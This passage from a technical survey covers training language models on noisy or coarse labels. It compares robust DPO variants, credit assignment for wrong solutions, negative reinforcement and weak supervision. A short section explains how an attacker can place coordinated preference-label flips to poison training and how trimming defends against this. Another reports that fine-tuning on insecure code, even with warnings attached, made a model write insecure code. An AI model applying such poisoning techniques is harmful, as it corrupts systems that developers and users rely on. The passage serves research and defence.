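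| Experiment | Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DPO | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | cDPO | 67.8 | 66.1 | 66.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | rDPO | 56.7 | 54.9 | 57.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

In the first experiment, robust DPO gave higher reward accuracy than label smoothing when 10% or 20% of the labels were flipped, but it produced worse answers. This is consistent with the probability of rejected answers falling too far, though Xu and colleagues did not report how far it fell. In the second experiment, β was only 0.01, so the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected answers had to grow by 139 units before label smoothing at ε = 0.2 reached its target. Longer training was also still improving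 results. With clean labels, DPO's win rate rose from 37.8% after one pass through the data to 50% after two, which may have favoured a loss that keeps widening the gap indefinitely.

### Discounting pairs that the model contradicts

Both corrections still push hard on a swapped pair once the model has learned to contradict it. At a margin of −2, label smoothing's weight is 0.68 and robust DPO's is 1.21. A third loss based on a single flip rate behaves differently. If every label has a chance ε of being wrong, the probability of the observed label is

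(1 − ε) × σ(m) + ε × σ(−m)

and training can minimise the negative logarithm of this. The weight is DPO's multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)σ(m) / ((1 − 2ε)σ(m) + ε)

This factor approaches zero when the margin is very negative, because a flip then explains the label much better than an error by the model.

Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, gets a similar effect without a flip rate. It guards against the possibility that the training pairs misrepresent the true preferences, and its loss covers a whole batch at once:

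Dr. DPO loss = −β′ × log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

In Dr. DPO, the constant β′ sets how strongly the loss discounts pairs that fit badly. The loss multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), where m is the pair's margin, and divides the result by the batch average of σ(m)^(1/β′). In a batch of two pairs with margins of 2 and −2, DPO gives the second pair 7.4 times the weight of the first. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 gives both pairs the same weight, 0.21.

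Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO to discount such pairs much more sharply. They replaced the divergence that DPO implicitly minimises with one that is less sensitive to outliers, which leads to the loss

Hölder-DPO loss = −(1 + γ) × σ(m)^γ + γ × σ(m)^(1+γ)

Its weight is γ(1 + γ) × σ(m)^γ × σ(−m)². At the default γ = 2, this is proportional to the square of KTO's weight, so it also peaks at m = 0 but falls faster on both sides.

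| Weight, with ε = 0.2 and γ = 2 | m = −6 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| cDPO | 0.798 | 0.681 | 0.3 | −0.081 | −0.198 |
| rDPO | 1.331 | 1.214 | 0.833 | 0.453 | 0.336 |
| Exact flip likelihood | 0.007 | 0.232 | 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.00004 | 0.066 | 0.375 | 0.066 | 0.00004 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, under their loss, a flipped pair's influence vanishes as the probability the model assigns to its label approaches zero. They state that no earlier DPO variant has this property, but the exact flip likelihood, which they did not examine, does have it. Dr. DPO seems to have it too, because differentiating the loss they print for it gives a weight that falls to zero for one extreme pair in an otherwise ordinary batch.

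The guarantee for Hölder-DPO assumes that a correctly trained model gives flipped labels almost no probability. This holds for clear-cut preferences but not for near-ties, where either label is quite likely. The guarantee also doesn't protect correctly labelled pairs with hard negatives. If such a pair's margin falls to −6, Hölder-DPO stops correcting it.

The experiments mostly met the assumption. In one, Fujisawa and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores, then trained GPT2-large on 10,000 pairs to continue film reviews positively. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. It also estimated the flip rate accurately up to 20%. When the true rate was 40%, it estimated 24%, although 93% of the pairs it flagged were flips. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flagged pairs were then flips. The best setting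 therefore depends on the flip rate, which a developer would not normally know.

Detection of flipped labels was almost perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF whose preferred answers come from GPT-4. Flips are unusually easy to spot in this dataset because GPT-4's style identifies the answer that should be preferred. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, even ordinary DPO reached 98.9% reward accuracy on it, compared with 68.2% on UltraFeedback. On a multilingual chat dataset with 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO.

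Fujisawa and colleagues also ran the method on the original HH-RLHF labels. It flagged about a quarter of the pairs, and removing them improved every method they tested. In many of the flagged pairs, both answers helped with a harmful request. Those look more like pairs with no good answer than pairs with swapped labels, so the improvement does not show that the method found swapped labels.

### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

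Annotators may make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip probability ε in the exact flip likelihood. It estimates ε by logistic regression on the answers' lengths, probabilities and implicit rewards, and alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. A pair with an ε of 0.5 has no effect on training, and a pair with a higher ε trains the language model to prefer the answer labelled as worse.

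The features are averages and absolute differences, so they are the same whichever answer the label favours. FA-DPO therefore uses them to estimate how error-prone a pair is, and only the margin indicates whether this particular label is wrong. This could be a problem for hard negatives, because Chen and colleagues found that hard pairs in HH-RLHF tend to be long. If long pairs are also mislabelled more often, FA-DPO could discount or reverse a correct label on a long, hard pair.

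On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's reward accuracy was 67.2%, 69.8% and 71.0% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, while DPO's fell from 61.8% to 55.4%. The gains in answer quality were smaller, with FA-DPO's win rate less than one point above label smoothing's at 10% and 20% flips and about three points above it at 30%. On Golden HH, FA-DPO won 88.9%, 82.9% and 87.7% of comparisons, while the best of the other methods won 82.8%, 62.3% and 58.1%.

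These tests suited FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues flipped a pair whenever a logistic model of its features gave a flip probability above 0.8, a fixed rule that FA-DPO's kind of model could learn. They did restrict FA-DPO to the length features, to imitate the mismatch it would face in practice. If flips were unrelated to the features, FA-DPO would estimate the same ε for every pair and reduce to the exact flip likelihood with a single flip rate.

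RE-PO uses the margin alone to calculate how likely each label is to be correct under the current model, then mixes the ordinary and swapped losses in that proportion. With an overall flip rate of 20%, a label on a pair with a margin of −2 has a 35% chance of being correct. The two losses partly cancel, leaving a weight of 0.23, the same as under the exact flip likelihood. A correctly labelled hard negative at this margin therefore loses about three-quarters of the weight that DPO would give it.

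### Adding a state for uninformative pairs

RE-PO treats every label as either right or swapped. PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, adds a third possibility, a tie, for pairs in which neither direction is worth learning. It trains with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of the run, then standardises each margin by subtracting the recent average and dividing by the recent standard deviation. A high standardised margin counts as evidence that the label is clean, a low one as evidence that it is swapped, and one near zero as weak evidence of a tie. The method weights three losses according to this evidence: DPO's, DPO's with the labels swapped, and log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin m towards zero. When no state stands out, the mixture stays close to ordinary DPO.

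Subtracting the average can make a correctly labelled pair look mislabelled if the model learns it slowly. Suppose the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of 0.2 has moved in the right direction, but its standardised margin is −0.8. If PLC-DPO gave "clean" and "flip" equal starting weights, it would, with its default settings, rate a flip about 18 times as likely as a correct label for this pair.

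Cho and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with UltraFeedback labels flipped at random. The table shows percentage win rates against DPO trained on clean labels. ROPO, an earlier method, filters out suspect pairs.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

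These figures come from one run per setting and 80 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. PLC-DPO leads by more than that, but it also won 66.9% of comparisons with no added flips, so most of its lead is not due to the added flips.

The tie state made a difference when the data contained real ties. Cho and colleagues replaced part of UltraFeedback with pairs whose two answers had equal scores, and randomly marked one answer in each as preferred. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no such pairs to 68.5% when they made up 30% of the data, while RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. On the original labels, removing the tie state lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%.

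PLC-DPO is much less reliable at finding flips among hard pairs. Cho and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flip score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5. With flips placed among hard pairs in the data for Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.29 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.37 at 10%, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. At the 5% rate, "flip" was the most likely state for 26% of all pairs, but the flipped pairs had an average flip score of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for the rest.

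A detector that does worse than guessing must be responding to a systematic pattern. If a pair is hard because the model ranks its responses opposite to the correct label, flipping the label makes it match the model's ranking. The flipped pair then looks clean, while unflipped hard pairs look flipped. Cho and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they point out that the unflipped pairs also contain natural errors, which would lower the score. In another of their tests with 20% flips, where the flips were not confined to hard pairs, the AUROC was 0.73.

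### Correcting only where the model objects

Luo and colleagues wanted to leave most labels alone. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

w × σ(m) + (1 − w) × σ(−m)

When w = 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at 0 its label is fully reversed. If w could be chosen freely for each pair, training could dismiss any label as wrong, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount. RW-DPO divides margins by their typical spread without subtracting their average, so a slowly learned pair keeps its full weight as long as its margin is positive.

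The method treats a hard negative with a negative margin just like a flipped label. With the language-model experiment's settings, a pair with a margin of −2 gets a w of about 0.64 when the spread is 1, which cuts its gradient weight from 0.88 to 0.07. The method never reverses a label with these settings.

The next table comes from the same experiment as the earlier comparison of the two basic corrections. Its last two rows show how much of each method's total correction fell on pairs with flipped labels.

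| Measure | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Win rate, RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Correction on flipped pairs, PLC-DPO | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Correction on flipped pairs, RW-DPO | 26% | 43% | 51% |

Both methods beat DPO trained on clean labels, even when 30% of the labels they trained on were flipped. PLC-DPO did so although it corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance. Luo and colleagues had to reconstruct those corrections from the finished model, so the corrections may have been more accurate earlier in training. RW-DPO identified flipped pairs better than chance, but it found only about 30% of them, and at a flip rate of 10%, three-quarters of the pairs it flagged had not been flipped.

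PLC-DPO and RW-DPO differed in how accurately they found flipped pairs but had nearly equal win rates, which suggests that finding flips was not the main source of the gain. With no added flips, they still won 53.8% and 52.8% of comparisons against DPO. The two methods also didn't make the model better at ranking answers. At flip rates of 10–30%, their average reward accuracy on clean test pairs was 62.4% and 63.0%, compared with 65.2% for DPO. Label smoothing had the lowest win rate, but its reward accuracy was 66.2%.

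None of these four teams tested KTO with injected flips. The nearest evidence is the success of Hölder-DPO, whose weight has a similar shape to KTO's. This success supports the idea that ignoring strongly contradicted labels helps when flips are clear-cut. But KTO compares single answers with a shared reference point, so the result may not apply to KTO.

### How much one label can reveal

Better detectors would still face a limit, because one vote carries little information. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random and we know what share of raters prefer each response. If 55% prefer A and the label is B, the chance that it was flipped is only 23%, because many raters genuinely prefer B. If 95% prefer A, the chance is about 83%.

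Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a detector given the true margin d is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 45% at a margin of 0.2, 27% at 1 and 5% at 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of roughly log n. For the 19,852 pairs in their experiment, this is about 9.9, a preference that only one rater in 20,000 would contradict. Collecting more pairs raises this threshold, but several independent labels for each pair would help, because a genuine minority vote is unlikely to recur as often as the majority's.

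Their simulations, which used a simple linear model with known true preferences, follow the same pattern. When all the flips fell on pairs with true margins of at least 4.5, RW-DPO flagged 98% of them, and 94% of the pairs it flagged were flips. When flips could fall on any pair with a true margin of at least 1.5, it flagged 70% of them. Luo and colleagues conclude that no method can undo flips on pairs with small true margins.

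A flipped label on a close call does less harm to raters' satisfaction, since almost half of them would have agreed with it. Arbitrary labels on near-ties can still do real damage, as they did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. A practical remedy is to weaken the push in both directions, as PLC-DPO's tie state does, without trying to determine which label was right.

When labels are flipped at random, judging each pair separately may add little to a good estimate of the overall flip rate. With 20% of labels flipped in the simulations, RW-DPO's estimate of the true preferences had a relative error of 0.285, compared with 0.289 for the exact flip likelihood with a single ε and 0.563 for DPO. All the methods were tuned on clean validation labels, which a developer with a noisy dataset may not have.

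### Flips placed by an attacker

An attacker can defeat methods that use the trained model to assess its own training data by choosing label flips that support each other. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a minority of flipped labels all fit one alternative preference. Plain DPO moves towards that preference, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO solution, stays near it, so the correct labels look suspicious. In their simulations, no method recovered the true preferences when 40% of labels were flipped in a pattern tied to an irrelevant feature.

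Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, avoid this circularity by not trying to detect flips. They assume an attacker can flip up to K labels and that the defender knows K but has no clean data. They study a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If v is the difference between the two answers' features, the gradient of DPO's loss on a pair is −βσ(−m)v with the original label and βσ(m)v with the swapped one. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add to 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the model's current weights.

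The defender can calculate before training how much damage flipping each pair's label could do. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest possible damage, and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight. Neither method accounts for how hard a pair is for the model. They keep near-miss negatives, whose features are almost the same as the preferred answer's, but remove or down-weight pairs of very different answers, even if the labels are correct.

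Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can move the gradient after trimming, but in its explicit form this limit is never lower than the one for undefended DPO. An attack on undefended DPO can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest scores divided by the number of pairs. The limit for Trim-K contains that same sum, to cover the possible shift from discarding clean pairs, plus the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. The actual shift from discarding pairs may be much smaller, so trimming can still help in practice. In experiments on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, it helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the pairs with the highest scores. Those experiments used the simplified model and some small nonlinear ones, so they do not establish how well trimming would protect a full language model, whose features change during training.

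## Answers marked wrong without saying where the error lies

Some labels are correct but too coarse, like the single "wrong" mark on the earlier ten-step maths solution whose only mistake is at step seven. If an update lowers that solution's log-probability by 5 units, spread evenly across the steps, each step loses 0.5. The six correct steps before the mistake lose 3 units in total, so the model becomes about 20 times less likely to write them. Once it has written them, it is only 39% less likely to make the mistake.

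Working out which parts of an answer deserve the credit or the blame is known as credit assignment.

### What cancels in a pair

A preference pair can protect the six correct steps if the preferred solution begins with the same text. Write S for the shared steps, and a and b for the rest of the preferred and rejected solutions. DPO compares

log p(A) − log p(B) = [log p(S) + log p(a after S)] − [log p(S) + log p(b after S)]

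The two log p(S) terms cancel, so the loss neither raises nor lowers the probability of the shared steps. Terms after the first difference don't cancel, even where the wording agrees. If both solutions end with "add the two totals", DPO raises the probability of that phrase after the right step seven and lowers it after the wrong one. Two solutions that a model writes independently usually differ within the first sentence, so almost nothing cancels in ordinary pairs.

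*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* reports problems with DPO on pairs that differ by only a few tokens, even though such pairs should be ideal because DPO acts only from the error onwards. In one pair, a user asks for the area of a hexagon and the four largest numbers in a list. The right answer calls two tools. The wrong answer makes the same calls but also gives the area tool the setting "n": 4, which belongs only to the second call. During training on such pairs, the gradient became very small and the right calls lost probability along with the wrong ones, which is another case of likelihood displacement.

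The paper attributes the small gradient to a reward margin near zero, but this can't be the whole reason. Every DPO run starts at a margin of zero, where the gradient's weight is 0.5, and the update still raises the probability of one token and lowers that of another where the two calls differ. It seems more likely that few tokens contribute to the update, or that the model soon separates the two calls and the weight falls.

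The paper recommends KTO instead, but the paper's algebra assumes that the right answer gets a larger weight than the wrong one. At the start of training with KTO's default settings, the two weights are equal, so the pushes on the shared tokens cancel just as they do in DPO. KTO training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for choosing tools and filling in their settings from 64.67 to 73.38. The paper gives no such score for DPO, so the experiment does not show which method handles these pairs better.

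### How much of a wrong answer is right

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions that a model produced during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average. The first error can come very late in longer solutions. *InT* (2026) found that more than 60% of first errors in the wrong solutions it examined came after the 50th step.

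Liu and colleagues also tested whether these openings were useful. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the model failed eight problems in all 32 attempts but solved each of them when it continued from one of its own correct openings. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they tried 32 continuations from every opening, which adds up to 1,024 extra attempts per problem. A fair comparison would need as many attempts from scratch.

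A more direct way to measure the value of wrong solutions is to train a model to imitate them. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B separately on two sets of 19,000 long solutions by the reasoning model R1 to the same problems. One set had right final answers and the other had wrong ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
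|---|---|---|
| None (the standard instruction-tuned model) | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Wrong solutions | 41.67 | 34.00 |
| Right solutions | 52.75 | 39.42 |

Yang and colleagues report a loss of 5–10% from using wrong solutions, while the printed scores show losses of 11.1 and 5.4 points. Either way, most of the benefit remained. R1 reasons much better than the model that imitated it, so even its failures contain planning, checking and changes of approach that the smaller model lacked.

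In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that training on wrong maths solutions can improve a model's performance in other subjects more than training on right ones. They fine-tuned five models on maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.5 on maths tests whether trained on right or wrong solutions, but on general reasoning tests it scored 66.2 after training on wrong solutions and 51.4 after training on right ones. Averaged over all five models, wrong solutions had an advantage of 12.0 points on general reasoning and 4.1 on planning and medical questions. When the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the advantage outside that domain was only 2.0 points on maths and 1.4 on the other tests.

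Tian and colleagues' own error analysis casts doubt on their explanation that varied errors keep a model from settling too quickly on a few solution templates. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify every "wrong" maths solution, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 to the evaluation system, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or the program had misread the answer given. So about 71% of these solutions may have been right. For MMLU, where the advantage was much smaller, the share was 23%. Tian and colleagues also don't describe matching the two sets problem by problem, as Yang and colleagues did, so the "wrong" set may simply have covered a wider range of problems.

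Some of the wrong solutions really were nearly correct, though. One problem gives a graph of the distance a driver covers in five hours. The model counts each line on the vertical axis as 40 miles instead of 20 but does everything else correctly, so it answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32.

### Training only on penalties

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that penalising wrong solutions from start to finish can work very well, even though these contain much good reasoning. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. Every token in a right solution gets a reward of +1, and every token in a wrong one gets −1.

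They split this into positive sample reinforcement, which trains only on the right solutions and raises their probability, and negative sample reinforcement, which trains only on the wrong solutions and lowers theirs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight solutions per problem. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

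| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO (both) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, right solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

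Training with penalties alone raised accuracy nearly as much as PPO and GRPO did, without the loss at Pass@256 that came with rewarding correct solutions. The AIME differences at Pass@256 are small in absolute terms, since the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems out of 30. The last row shows Weighted-REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues' method.

Positive reinforcement is meant to raise the total probability of correct solutions, and negative reinforcement is meant to lower the total probability of wrong ones. Because these two totals add up to one, the two methods would make the same update if the model could sample every possible solution, leaving aside details such as averaging over length.

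Rewarding right solutions and penalising wrong ones have different effects because training uses only eight solutions. Raising the probability of one right solution takes probability from other right solutions that the model didn't happen to write, and makes the same one more likely to turn up next time. Lowering the probability of a wrong solution makes it less likely to turn up again, so the process corrects itself. This would explain why rewarding right solutions reduced variety and penalising wrong ones did not.

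### Why the correct steps survive

Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of penalties to the model's prior, the probabilities it has already learned. As with output W in the earlier four-output example, penalising the model's first choice moves most of the lost probability to its next most likely choices, which are often sensible too.

The push is also weaker on tokens to which the model gives high probability. In the softmax calculation behind that example, a token at 99% gets a fiftieth of the push that a token at 50% gets. Much of the correct text in a wrong solution is routine algebra and grammar that the model predicts with near certainty, so a penalty barely changes it. The penalty also has little effect on mistakes that the model predicts with the same certainty.

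Fresh sampling gives good openings further protection. Suppose a model has two equally likely ways to open a solution, and one leads to the right answer 30% of the time and the other 10%. Negative reinforcement penalises the better opening in 70% of its samples and the worse one in 90%. Because probabilities must sum to one, the better opening becomes more likely on average, even though most of its samples are penalised. A fixed dataset with one wrong solution per problem doesn't provide this comparison, so a good opening can become less likely.

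The two sets of findings are compatible. Imitating a stronger model's wrong solutions helps because most of their text is worth copying, while penalising a model's own wrong solutions, over many samples, most strongly discourages whatever distinguishes them from its correct ones.

Penalties on good steps need many samples to average out. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) compared one reward for a whole sequence of actions with a separate reward for each action, in an artificial task where the best action at every step is known. Separate rewards always worked better, and their advantage grew with longer sequences, rarer good actions and fewer samples per problem, the conditions in which those penalties are least likely to average out.

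### When penalties alone fail

Negative reinforcement can bring out only abilities the model already has. Zhu and colleagues' results for a second model, Qwen3-4B, illustrate this. They trained it without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Penalties alone brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 that the original model reaches with thinking switched on. They acknowledge that they worked mainly with Qwen models, which are already strong at maths, and that performance declined after several hundred steps of penalties alone. Adding back the correct solutions at a low weight prevented the decline.

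Other models did worse. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the split on three models and compared it with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both correct and incorrect solutions.

| Starting model | Effect of training on wrong solutions only |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Improved, but less than with both kinds; Pass@32 similar to DAPO's |
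| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No steady progress, and eventually garbled text |

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to training that only lowers probabilities. Penalties keep moving probability away from the likely tokens, and because no right solutions are reinforced, some of it goes to irrelevant tokens. Training the same model on right solutions alone also failed, because the model learned to guess answers without working them out. In their tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving right solutions half the weight of wrong ones worked best.

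Penalties can also reduce variety. Tang and colleagues found that stronger penalties on high-probability tokens kept the model's choices spread out, while stronger penalties on low-probability tokens narrowed them, as the squeezing effect predicts. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this narrowing limits ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses both rewards and penalties. They alternate it with phases in which the model imitates its own less likely solutions. On one competition, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a Pass@128 of 63.33 with this method, 10 points higher than with GRPO.

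### Finding the faulty step

The alternative is to locate the error and penalise that part of the answer. One approach is to use training pairs that diverge only at the error. In the ten-step example, the preferred and rejected answers would share the first six steps, then the preferred answer would continue with a correct step seven and the rejected answer with the faulty one. DPO then penalises only the faulty step and whatever follows it in the rejected answer.

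One way to find the faulty step is to restart the solution from several points and see how often it reaches the right answer. If six of ten continuations from the end of step six succeed, but none of ten from the end of step seven do, the error is almost certainly in step seven. VinePPO estimates success rates this way, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). The method needs no human labels, but running ten continuations from each step of a ten-step answer means generating 100 more partial solutions.

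A process reward model, which scores each step separately, takes less compute to run. But its scores are often biased, and Liu and colleagues argue that training should not treat them as rewards to maximise. Their method, VPPO, uses the model only to find the first incorrect step. A correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the part before the first incorrect step gets a smaller reward, α, and the rest gets 0. VPPO then subtracts the average reward over the group of solutions.

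Suppose a group contains one right solution and the ten-step wrong one, with steps of equal length and α = 0.5. The right solution scores 1 and the wrong one averages 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the group average is 0.65. Subtracting that average gives +0.35 for the right solution, −0.15 for the first six steps of the wrong one, and −0.65 for steps seven to ten. The six correct steps are still penalised, so for stronger models Liu and colleagues raise any negative value on a correct opening to zero. With whole-answer rewards, the same subtraction would give −0.5 to all ten steps.

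VPPO also provides a training signal when every solution in a group is wrong, a case from which GRPO learns nothing. Liu and colleagues report that VPPO beat both whole-answer rewards and earlier uses of process reward models on several maths tests, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or many.

Treating every step after the first error as bad suits short solutions better than long ones. Yang and colleagues give a wrong 15-step solution to the problem of adding up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. At step two, the model adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which leads to a total of 2,093. At step four, it adds the numbers one by one and gets the correct total, 2,107, which step five confirms with another formula. At step six, the model returns to 2,093, its final answer. VPPO would reward only step one and would penalise steps four and five, which caught the error.

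Yang and colleagues' method allows for such recoveries. A language model and a process reward model each judge every step of a wrong solution, and a step that fixes an earlier error or starts a new approach can count as correct. If both judges accept a step, training halves the penalty on its tokens. Yang and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1, and compared their method with other ways to use the same fixed set of solutions.

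| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.58 | 49.58 | 91.80 | 52.40 | 66.09 |
| Imitating right solutions only | 62.92 | 50.75 | 92.20 | 52.69 | 64.64 |
| DPO | 69.83 | 49.00 | 92.88 | 51.61 | 65.83 |
| Equal penalty on every token | 70.50 | 52.00 | 93.98 | 53.26 | 67.44 |
| Half penalty on correct steps | 72.17 | 54.42 | 93.36 | 53.84 | 68.45 |

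Halving the penalty on correct steps scored one point higher on average than penalising all steps equally, while DPO on whole answers ended slightly below the starting model. It is less clear that the gain came from identifying the correct steps. The language model and the process reward model labelled 43% of the tokens in wrong solutions differently. Yet training with the language model's labels, the process reward model's labels, or only the steps both marked correct gave AIME averages of 62.75, 63.08 and 63.30, compared with 61.25 for equal penalties. If such different selections work almost equally well, part of the gain may come from penalising wrong solutions less overall. A run that halved the penalty on randomly chosen steps would test this, but Yang and colleagues do not report one.

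Other recent work tries to do without a separate judge. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the model its own failed solution and asks it to name the first step it cannot justify, not the step where the failure becomes visible. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains an error detector from whole-answer labels alone. The method relies on the fact that a chain of reasoning is faulty if any of its steps is, so a detector trained on many good and bad chains can learn which steps make a chain faulty.

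However, a solution can reach the right final answer without sound reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* found between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside marked errors in the correct solutions it examined at different points in a GRPO run. Rewarding the whole answer makes these errors more likely, and methods that search only wrong solutions miss them.

### Errors flagged only in the text

Some training data describes the error exactly, but only in words. A programming tutorial may show an insecure database query under the comment "DO NOT USE". In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether a model learns to avoid such code. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on several kinds of text, mixed with clean code, then asked it for functions that could be written securely or insecurely.

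| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with explicit warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions, such as fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference. The rates are all consistent with about 30 outputs per condition, which would make the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% only two outputs. A test that small could miss a moderate benefit from the warnings, but not a large one.

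Supervised fine-tuning has no minus sign. For a warning followed by code, the loss is

−log p(warning) − log p(code after the warning)

and training reduces it by making both more likely. The model did learn what the warning goes with, since every output from the version trained on warnings contained the warning as well. What it learned was to write the two together. This is also why imitating wrong solutions passes on their good reasoning: the loss treats every token as a target, whatever a reader would make of it.

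Instructions given afterwards did not help much. Enkhbayar tried 15 prompts, and telling the model to write secure code or act as a security expert had no effect. Telling it that its training might be compromised brought the rate down to zero, but a developer would already have to know about the problem to use that prompt.

To make the insecure code less likely, the developer has to change the loss, for example by using DPO with the insecure version as the rejected answer and a secure version as the preferred one. If the two versions are identical up to the line that creates the flaw, the log-probabilities of the lines before it cancel in the loss.

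## Training when the judge is unreliable

A judge that does not understand the task makes systematic errors, which do not cancel out as random label flips partly do. For instance, if the judge cannot follow a certain kind of algebra, a model trained on its verdicts may learn a wrong step as correct.

### A small model supervising a larger one

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used small language models to stand in for unreliable people. To train a larger model, they used a small one to produce demonstrations to imitate and comparisons for DPO.

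They split each training set in half and fine-tuned the small model on the correct answers in one half. The model then answered the questions in the other half, getting many of them wrong. A second copy learned to judge by picking the correct answer from pairs in which the other answer came from a partly trained model.

Gemma 2B supervised Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the school maths problems, and Mistral-7B supervised Llama 3 70B on the same dataset. Gemma also supervised Llama on BIRD, where a model answers questions by writing database queries. It supervised Mistral on SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse.

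The larger models became more accurate than the small models they had imitated, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. They were still much less accurate than the same models trained on correct answers.

DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse, even though it trained only on the 15% of verdicts in which the judge was most confident. This selection helped Mistral, whose GSM8K accuracy after one round was 36% with it and 32% without it. When Ye and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that had the right answers, DPO did improve the same flawed starting model, so the poor comparisons were a large part of the problem.

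### Why no value of β works well

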